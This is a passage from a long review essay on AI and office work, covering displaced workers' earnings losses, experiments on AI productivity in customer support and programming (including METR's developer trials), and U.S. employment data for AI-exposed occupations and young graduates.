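Between the late 1970s and 1986, the gap in annual earnings grew by about $5,200, or 24 percent of what the displaced workers had earned before. A before-and-after comparison would have put the loss at $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they would otherwise have had. Across the whole sample, workers were still losing about 25 percent of their earlier earnings five years after they left their jobs. Even those who found new jobs in the same industry had large losses.

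Three-quarters of these people had worked in manufacturing, so the result might have little bearing on offices. A later study, *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018), is more relevant. It used records from Washington State to follow people who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs around the Great Recession. About 41 percent came from a group of industries that includes information, finance, and professional and administrative services. Five years later, the displaced workers earned 16 percent less than similar people who had kept their jobs. In the first year nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours, but after five years more than half came from lower hourly pay. Both studies compare displaced workers with people who stayed in one job for years, and few workers are that secure, so the losses may be somewhat overstated.

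Job loss seems to be worse when technology is the cause. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses the skill requirements in online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. It attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker doesn't have, so the worker moves to another occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less.

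Economists at Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion from surveys that tracked more than 20,000 Americans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*). In the ten years after losing a job, the real earnings of people displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. People displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also bought homes later and were less likely to be married at any given age.

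Some displaced workers lose much more than others. In the Goldman data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which models AI adoption at a pace workers can't keep up with, uses survey data on displaced workers' pay in their new jobs. Young workers kept about 95 percent of their former weekly pay, prime-age workers 92 percent and older workers 74 percent. These figures exclude people who never found another job. By contrast, the Pennsylvania researchers' companion article, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), reports that losses depended only slightly on age, but its sample left out anyone born before 1930 and so had few people close to retirement.

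The timing of job losses matters at least as much. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up the earnings men lost in the years after a mass layoff. The men were under 50 and had been in the job for at least three years (NBER, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*). They lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If the fast forecast is right, displacement could push unemployment above 8 percent, and each lost job would then do more damage than if the same losses were spread over a decade of low unemployment.

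Defenders of automation can reply that these harms come from layoffs, and that a firm can automate without laying anybody off. It can wait for clerks to retire or resign and not replace them. This protects the current staff, but people who would have taken those jobs still have to find something else. Defenders can also argue more generally that economies have always grown by shedding some kinds of work. Jacobson and colleagues cite an official estimate that 20 million Americans lost jobs in plant closings and permanent layoffs during the 1980s, and they accept that the economy as a whole benefits from such restructuring. If the benefits are large enough, they are a reason to compensate the people who lose their jobs rather than preserve those jobs.

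### Small savings and who receives them

One objection to automating routine work is that it sometimes saves too little to create much work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe this "so-so" automation in *Automation and New Tasks*. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Output per worker rises, but three people lose their jobs and the shop has no new work for them. Part of the cashiers' work hasn't been automated, since customers now scan their own shopping. An office does much the same when it replaces a clerk with an online form that applicants fill in themselves.

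The earnings losses make this argument stronger. Davis and von Wachter estimate that men who lose their jobs when unemployment is low lose 1.4 years of pay. If the same is true of a clerk who earns $45,000 a year, losing her job costs her $63,000. Software that does her work for 95 percent of her wage saves her employer $2,250 a year, so the savings would take 28 years to match her loss. If the software costs 10 percent of her wage, it saves $40,500 a year and the savings match her loss in less than two years. The employer will automate in both cases, because it keeps the savings and doesn't bear her loss.

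A defender of automation might answer that so-so software often gets better, and that firms learn to use it by adopting it early. That was a reasonable bet on language models in 2023. But the argument is weak when an employer expects no improvement and merely prefers software to staff. In that case, people as a whole would be better off if the employer refused to automate the task or waited until the software was good.

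Even large savings may go mostly to owners. Acemoglu and colleagues point to decades of rising inequality and a falling labour share in the United States, and to widespread concern that AI will speed up both. But if several competing firms process invoices with the same software, they will have to cut their prices, and their customers will receive much of the gain. In a public office, the savings go to taxpayers or to the people waiting for service. If owners do keep the money, a government can tax it, which is a less expensive way to share profits than forcing companies to keep paying people for work that nobody needs.

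### Which objections policy could meet

Better policy could most fully address the objection about owners, because governments can redistribute money, though those who gain from automation may have the influence to prevent it. Policy could also resolve much of the confusion over errors. If the law made the company in the invoice example pay its suppliers for the time they spend dealing with its mistakes, the company would count their hours as well as its own and would stop using AI at an error rate of 5.2 percent instead of 9.3 percent. A right of appeal to a person would help those for whom compensation comes too late. So-so automation is harder to prevent, because officials can't easily tell which software will improve, but a government can at least stop taxing wages more heavily than machines.

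Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs, could replace part of their lost earnings, and retraining could help some of them find better jobs. But Lachowska and colleagues found that losing an employer who paid unusually well explained only 11 percent of the fall in earnings. They conclude that most of the fall occurs because the new job doesn't use skills that were useful in the old one, or because the worker was a good match for that particular employer. A clerk who has spent 20 years learning how one office works can't take that knowledge to another, and a few months of training can't replace it.

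A subsidy also can't fully resolve the training objection. A government can pay firms to hire beginners and count how many they take on, but it can't check whether experts pass on what they know. Ordinary contracts fail in Ide's model for the same reason. In that model, the harm can occur even when the number of junior jobs doesn't fall, so a programme could meet its hiring target without preventing the harm.

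Some people also object to automation because they like the work, or because they want to deal with a person. Compensation doesn't address either objection. A public office could keep a staffed counter, and an employer could let clerks choose which tasks to hand over, as long as the cost was small. But workers in the Stanford survey disagreed widely about whether the same tasks should be automated, so any general rule would take work from some people who value it and leave others with work they would rather give up.

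## Experiments on how much AI helps workers, and which workers

The case for automating office work assumes that AI makes the work faster without making it much worse. The best test of this is an experiment in which researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others, then compare what the two groups get done. If researchers assign the tool at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between them is probably due to the tool. Most published trials tested models from 2022 to 2024, which could suggest text or code but couldn't carry out a long assignment as current agents can. The sizes of the gains are now mostly of historical interest, but the trials still show who benefits when AI gives advice and a person does the work.

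### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as it introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages and didn't assign it randomly, so the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour. Newer and less skilled agents resolved about 30 percent more. The best agents gained almost no speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

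The likely reason is that the model was trained on good agents' chats, so its suggestions gave beginners what the best agents already knew. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Agents who used the assistant also seem to have learned from it, because they stayed more productive than before even when outages stopped its suggestions.

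Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe a randomised trial with 5,940 customer-service agents at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, in January and February 2024. All had less than a year in the job. An AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter overall. They used the suggestions in just over a fifth of chats, and even an agent who used them in every chat would save an estimated 4 percent or so of chat time. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days.

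The weakest agents again gained most. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings in the bottom fifth by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered them in the top fifth by 0.28. The top agents appear to have spent more time in other chats, leaving customers waiting. Both effects may be overstated, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad month anyway. Among agents with the assistant, the bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points in total. That is almost exactly the estimated effect, so the estimate makes no allowance for an ordinary rebound.

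### Writing, office software and programming

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time taken by 0.83 standard deviations. If the scores and times follow a bell curve, an average writer with ChatGPT would write better than about two-thirds of those without it, and faster than about four-fifths. Weaker writers gained the most from using ChatGPT.

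Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina in late 2025 with a newer model, GPT-4.1. They asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap was 0.14. Everybody then answered further questions without AI. Those who had used it earlier did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, so they hadn't just copied the AI's answer.

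AI can also get in the way of learning. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas summarises an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it.

The broadest trial of office software is by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Microsoft, which sells the tool, ran the trial with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half of 7,137 workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise emails, draft documents and take notes on meetings. Access to Copilot cut the time spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent of their email time, and they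 appeared to finish documents 5 to 25 percent faster. Time in meetings, which workers can't shorten on their own, didn't change.

In programming, Cui and colleagues combined the results of three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. Less experienced developers gained more. However, Imas notes that the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some developers may have been trying the AI's suggestions until one worked. The number of pull requests can also rise without more work getting done if AI leads people to split a job into smaller pieces.

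### METR's trial of experienced programmers

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed a trial to avoid that problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the same open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

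AI increased the time the programmers took by 19 percent. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning 38 percent.

Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI could add little to what they already knew about their projects, and it lacked information about each project's unwritten habits. Some programmers found working with AI less tiring, which may be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this.

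With only 16 programmers in the study, the data are consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent saving the programmers thought they had made. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well have helped, and the models used are now long out of date. The gap between how fast people think they work with AI and how fast they actually work may last longer, since better models don't necessarily make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them. That gap also casts doubt on surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves.

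### Why later trials are harder to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
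| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks they probably understate the saving, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some programmers from taking part.

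Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 4 of 20 hours, or 20 percent. If she keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 2 of 16 hours, or 12.5 percent. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts METR's results for missing tasks and programmers, which raises the overall saving from about 6 percent to about 20. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so 20 percent is closer to an upper guess than a best estimate.

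Agents also make working time harder to measure. A programmer may set an agent to work on one task and do another while waiting, and it isn't obvious how to divide the hour between them. People also take on different tasks when AI makes them faster to do. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would have taken a week without AI, and that they wouldn't have made if it still took that long.

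One way around these problems is to give everyone the same task and compare two models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which suggests that the newer model helped much more on that task. The result doesn't show how either model compares with having no AI, and few trials have tested 2026 agents against that baseline.

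### Why a faster task may not help the firm

Suppose a team's programmers write 20 changes a week, and one senior engineer has just enough time to review them. AI raises the programmers' output by 26 percent, to about 25 changes, but the engineer can still review only 20. If code written with AI takes her 10 percent longer to check, she gets through about 18, so the team delivers fewer changes than before even though its programmers write more.

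Something like this seems to be happening in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers that the analytics company Faros AI had collected by May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. These records can't prove that AI was the cause, but they fit Chen and Stratton's finding that slower reviews kept part of the gain in coding from reaching finished software.

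The bottleneck matters less in customer support, where one agent usually handles a whole chat and an agent who finishes faster can take the next customer. Much routine office work is more like customer support than software development, although a claim that needs a supervisor's approval still has to wait for it.

Time saved on one task may also go to another that is worth less to the firm. Regular Copilot users had about four more hours of uninterrupted time a week, but Dillon and colleagues found no clear increase in the number of documents these users wrote. The data covered what people did in Microsoft's programs but not the content of their work, so the documents may have been better. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may hold more of them instead of clearing their schedules.

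### Whether novices still gain most when AI acts on its own

AI suggestions help beginners most because they supply knowledge beginners lack. That advantage disappears when AI does the whole task, because neither the beginner nor the expert is doing it. The person still has to decide what to ask for and notice when something has gone wrong, and experienced people are probably better at both.

Alibaba tested an AI agent for customer service chats in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the company randomly assigned 647 workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an agent that handled the simplest ones, about 6 percent of the total. These simple chats became 16.8 percent shorter and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but ratings for these chats fell by 0.41 points. The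 workers supervising the agent also had more attention for their other chats, which became slightly faster and earned slightly higher ratings.

The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
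| Worker took over a problem beyond the agent | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| Worker took over after software detected frustration | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |

All of the time saved came from chats the agent finished alone. Taking over a chat took workers longer than handling it from the start, and they put less effort into helping customers who were already angry. Some of those customers would have been angry with anyone, so the agent didn't cause all of the low ratings. A 2026 agent would presumably finish more chats alone, but the remaining ones could be harder and more unpleasant on average.

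The main results from this trial compare kinds of chat rather than novices and experts, so they don't settle who gains from agents. Other evidence suggests that novices may gain less. Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 software developers, in which most of the gains went to experienced developers and beginners gained little, if anything. Imas reports that in a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, an AI adviser raised the results of strong businesses by about 15 percent and lowered those of weak ones by 8 to 10 percent. SIEPR explains that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. The adviser only made suggestions, but choosing which to follow is much like supervising an agent.

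Skill with AI may also differ from skill at the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without AI. How much they improved depended on how well they could question the AI and check its answers, not on their grades or what they already knew. So the finding that novices gain most is well supported for tools that suggest answers in fairly standard work, but it may not hold for agents.

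### What the trials can say about jobs

None of these trials tracked employment in a market. They compared workers over periods from about 20 minutes to several months, mostly while their employers' prices and staffing plans stayed the same for both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data don't show wages or the overall demand for labour. They add that a company could respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them or by developing AI that replaces them.

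A trial can measure how much time AI saves on each case, which is one of the numbers needed to forecast employment. An agent who resolves 15 percent more issues an hour spends about 13 percent less time on each. As in the claims-clerk example, the effect on jobs also depends on how much demand grows, which the trial can't measure.

The gains for novices could lead companies to hire more junior workers or fewer. If a beginner becomes fully useful after two months instead of six, a company has less reason to pay for experience, so it might hire more beginners and fewer veterans. But it might also hire nobody for a while, because the novices it already has can now handle the extra chats.

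## Employment and unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI

National statistics show how many people work in each occupation and how many are looking for work, which the trials don't measure. Researchers usually rank occupations by their exposure to AI and check whether the more exposed ones have done worse since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Across workers of all ages, they have mostly found no clear difference. Some clerical and customer service jobs are disappearing, but office work was shrinking long before generative AI.

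### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University runs one of the best-known trackers of AI's effect on American jobs. It follows the mix of occupations, meaning the share of workers in each job, because any important restructuring of the economy should change those shares. If clerks went from 12 to 11 percent of all workers and nurses from 2 to 3 percent, while every other share stayed the same, the mix would have changed by one percentage point.

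In its update of 14 October 2026, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* puts the recent pace of change close to that after 1984, when computers spread commercially, and after 1996, when the internet did.

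That comparison is only mildly reassuring. Computers moved a great many people out of routine work, but over decades, so a similar pace now would fit the slow forecast. The comparison would also miss job losses that hit every occupation at the same rate, because the mix of occupations would stay the same.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

People can move between occupations without much harm, so Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment instead. Their Anthropic study compares the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, in which unemployed people report their last job. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed workers, who more often work in person. Since then, the two groups' rates have moved similarly. The exposed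 workers' rate has risen slightly relative to the unexposed workers' rate since ChatGPT's release, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A null result rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they would have detected a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. About 3 percent of the exposed group were unemployed, so they would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled the rate to 6 percent. If employers had laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth, the group's rate would have reached 43 percent. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data up to January 2026 and found a relative rise of 0.21 points, with a range of −0.15 to 0.58.

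SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, finds a similar result using a different measure of exposure. It reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Its work extends an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. EIG (2025) cautions that the exposed workers are better paid and better educated, and that 70 percent of the least exposed are men, so unemployment in the two groups could change differently for reasons unrelated to AI.

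Exposed workers also start with a lower unemployment rate, so a comparison in percentage points understates the relative rise in their unemployment. Suppose the rates started at 2 percent for the most exposed workers and 5 percent for the least exposed. A rise of 0.77 points would increase the number of unemployed people in the most exposed group by 38 percent, while a rise of 0.85 points would increase it by 17 percent in the least exposed group. Both measures are valid, but with starting rates like these, the claim that unemployment rose no faster among exposed workers would be true only in percentage points.

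Unemployment can also stay low while jobs disappear steadily, because people don't remain unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that 45 percent of unemployed people stop being unemployed each month. On that assumption, if 10,000 clerks lost their jobs and started looking for work every month, 360,000 would have lost their jobs after three years, but only about 22,000 would be unemployed at any one time. A little over half of those who left unemployment would have found work, and the rest would have stopped looking. The survey counts neither group as unemployed, so a test for lost jobs has to measure employment as well.

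### Clerical and customer service jobs

In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics picked out 18 occupations it had reason to expect AI to affect. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* gives the full list, which includes translators, paralegals and fashion models. Seven of the 18 are clerical or customer service jobs: procurement clerks, credit clerks, customer service representatives and four kinds of secretaries (executive, legal, medical and other).

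Employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent. Secretaries outside medicine, law and executive offices lost 31,030 jobs, or 1.8 percent. Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks had the steepest fall since May 2022, at 26.2 percent.

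Medical secretaries were the big exception among the clerical jobs. Their employment grew rapidly, while employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent, the second annual decline in a row. Medical secretaries do much of the same scheduling and paperwork as other secretaries, but American health care is expanding and needs more of it. Exposure to AI can't explain why employment is rising for one kind of secretary and falling for another, though demand for what their employers sell can explain part of the difference.

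Leaving out the occupation that did best makes the group look worse, with a 1.6 percent fall in employment across the other 17. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs, so that fall is at most about 160,000 jobs, and customer service representatives account for 130,180 of those. Without customer service representatives, who did worst, the remaining 16 occupations together shrank by less than half a percent. This suggests trouble in customer service, where companies began using AI early, more than a general decline in exposed work. The bureau said the list "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive".

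Office and administrative support jobs made up 12.2 percent of American employment in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024). The bureau put the share at 11.8 percent a year later, and at 11.4 percent in *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. The number of these jobs must have fallen too. For it to stay at 18.5 million at the 2025 share, total employment would have had to grow by 7 percent in two years, and it grew by only 0.8 percent in the second.

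Employment of secretaries was already falling before ChatGPT, which makes the recent decline hard to attribute to AI. Savage (2026), in *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, reports that the United States had about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004 and 2.1 million twenty years later. That is an average loss of about 2.5 percent a year, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The latest fall of 1.8 percent among general secretaries is no faster, although the two figures come from different surveys and may not cover exactly the same jobs.

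Meng and Chen checked for earlier trends across 686 occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2025, employment grew about 2.7 percent less in occupations whose observed exposure to AI was 18 percentage points higher. The pattern had probably begun earlier, because the difference was 1.6 percent between 2016 and 2019, though the range for that estimate just includes zero. When they compared occupations only within the same broad group, such as one office job with another, the recent difference shrank to 0.7 percent and was indistinguishable from zero. AI may have sped up the decline of office work, but these figures can't separate any such effect from the decline already under way.

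The bureau's estimates are also slow to reflect recent changes. Its May 2025 estimates combine data from six survey dates, and Meng and Chen put the share of work done with generative AI at zero for the earliest two. The estimates would therefore show only part of a sudden fall in clerical employment in early 2025.

Another problem with exposure scores is that they group growing jobs with shrinking ones. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, compares average employment in 2017–19 with the period from January 2023 to June 2026. Employment fell by about 2.6 percent in the least exposed occupations and rose by 9.3 percent in the most exposed. In the most exposed occupations, the number of men grew by 17.8 percent and the number of women by only 0.5 percent. Women hold nearly all secretarial jobs, which may account for some of that gap.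 Because the comparison starts years before ChatGPT, the growth is weak evidence of AI's effect, but it shows that average employment in "exposed occupations" can rise while clerks lose work.

Researchers disagree on whether clerks belong in the exposed group. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. A comparison based on use may therefore leave out some of the office workers whose jobs are most in doubt.

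### Programmers

Programmers use AI heavily, so any effect on employment might be expected to appear among them first. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research that finds employment in coding-heavy occupations has continued to grow since AI tools arrived, though more slowly. It also cites figures that the job site Indeed published in July 2026, which show that job postings for software developers grew faster over the previous year than postings for other occupations.

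Slower growth can still mean fewer jobs than there would have been. If an occupation used to grow by 4 percent a year and now grows by 1 percent, after three years it has about 8 percent fewer jobs than it would have had at the old rate, even if no one is laid off. But the old rate is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI, because technology companies hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

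Job postings are an imperfect measure because they count advertisements rather than people hired, and they can grow quickly after a slump without returning to their old level. Still, developer postings were recovering while coding agents were getting much better. If better agents simply replaced programmers, postings should have kept falling. The recovery fits the idea that customers order more software when it gets cheaper.

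### How much job loss the null results leave room for

Meng and Chen of New York University asked how many lost jobs would be consistent with null results like these. Their benchmark was the time that workers say AI saves them, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all working hours. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, a country with about 160 million workers would have about 2.2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs. They then used their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations to check whether the employment data could rule out a loss of that size.

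1. They measured the change in employment. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by 1.3 percent relative to the less exposed ones. The data are consistent with anything from a 5.0 percent fall to a 7.6 percent rise.
2. They estimated the difference in AI use, assuming that hours spent with AI are proportional to observed exposure. Their figures imply that people in the more exposed occupations do about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI.
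3. They divided the worst case by that difference. A 5.0 percent fall over 12.8 points of AI use is 0.39, so 100 hours of work with AI have removed at most 39 hours' worth of jobs.
4. They compared this with the time saved. Workers report saving about 0.36 of an hour for each hour they use AI. If employers cut jobs by the full amount, 100 hours of work with AI would remove 36 hours' worth of jobs.

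Since 36 is less than 39, the data can't rule out that employers have cut an hour of work for every hour saved. The table converts the results into changes in employment. The percentages are approximate because Meng and Chen use logarithms.

| | Employment in exposed occupations, relative to the others | Hours' worth of jobs removed per 100 hours of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case consistent with the data | −5.0% | 39 |
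| All saved time becomes lost jobs | −4.6% | 36 |
| No effect | 0% | 0 |
| Central estimate | +1.3% | −10 |
| Best case consistent with the data | +7.6% | −58 |

These results don't make full conversion likely. The central estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster than the others, and the data are at least as consistent with a modest gain in jobs as with a loss. The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also small. In a version that allows for trends from 2015 to 2019, the worst case is 0.38, and that version excluded full conversion until Meng and Chen ran many more simulations. Another comparison, which follows a design by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, has a wider margin, with a worst case of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

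The calculation's weakest assumption seems to be that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, reported AI hours rise only about a quarter as steeply as that, though the estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, the difference in AI use would be about 3 points instead of 12.8. Even if employers then turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in exposed occupations would fall by only about 1 percent relative to the others, far too little for this survey to detect.

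Meng and Chen also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation, and that nothing besides AI has affected exposed and unexposed occupations differently since 2022. Brookings lists several things that might have, including pandemic over-hiring, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. If displaced clerks take jobs in less exposed occupations, the gap between the two groups overstates the number of jobs lost. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made many of the choices behind the calculation after seeing the results.

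Displacement could also exceed their benchmark. The benchmark depends on workers' own estimates of the time they save, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong. It also leaves out work that software sends directly to a model. Automating that work could cut clerical jobs without saving the remaining clerks any time.

Even so, the figures rule out mass displacement up to early 2026. If millions of office workers had lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the losses would have shown up in the unemployment comparison. If they had moved to other occupations or stopped looking for work, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen behind by more than is consistent with the data. Losses spread evenly across all occupations would have raised national unemployment, which was only 4.2 percent in June 2026.

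A loss of a few percent of jobs in exposed occupations is still possible, as is a much larger loss in a single occupation such as customer service. Averages for all ages could also hide a fall in hiring of young people, although *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) suggests that AI could hold down pay without reducing the number of jobs.

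The same surveys will become more informative if people use AI more. Suppose the difference in AI use between more and less exposed occupations doubled to about 26 percentage points, and each hour of use still saved 0.36 of an hour. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, relative employment in the more exposed occupations would fall by about 9 percent, well outside the present margin of error. If employment in those occupations still hadn't fallen behind, that would be much stronger evidence against the forecast of fast losses than the figures so far.

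## The fall in entry-level hiring and its possible causes

Overall employment in exposed occupations has held up, but young people are finding it harder to get their first jobs in them. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Employers have been laying off few people but also hiring few, which hurts beginners most because they have no job to keep. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* says low hiring is a major cause of graduates' difficulties. Young workers suffer in most slowdowns, so these figures don't show that AI is responsible. A better test is whether beginners have done worse in exposed occupations than in others.

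### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The study uses records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many American companies. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It ranks occupations by the 2023 exposure scores and divides them into fifths.

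Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study finds no widespread displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had kept pace, 100 jobs in the exposed occupations would have become 110, but they became 89:

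0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19 percent.

The 19 percent is therefore the gap between the two groups, and employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. For every 100 workers in this age group at the start, about 57 were in the exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent.

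Earlier versions of the study reported shortfalls of 13 percent and then 16 percent, using a statistical model that adjusts for changes affecting a whole firm. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 19 percent from the simpler calculation above, though people often quote the three as a series. By that calculation, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

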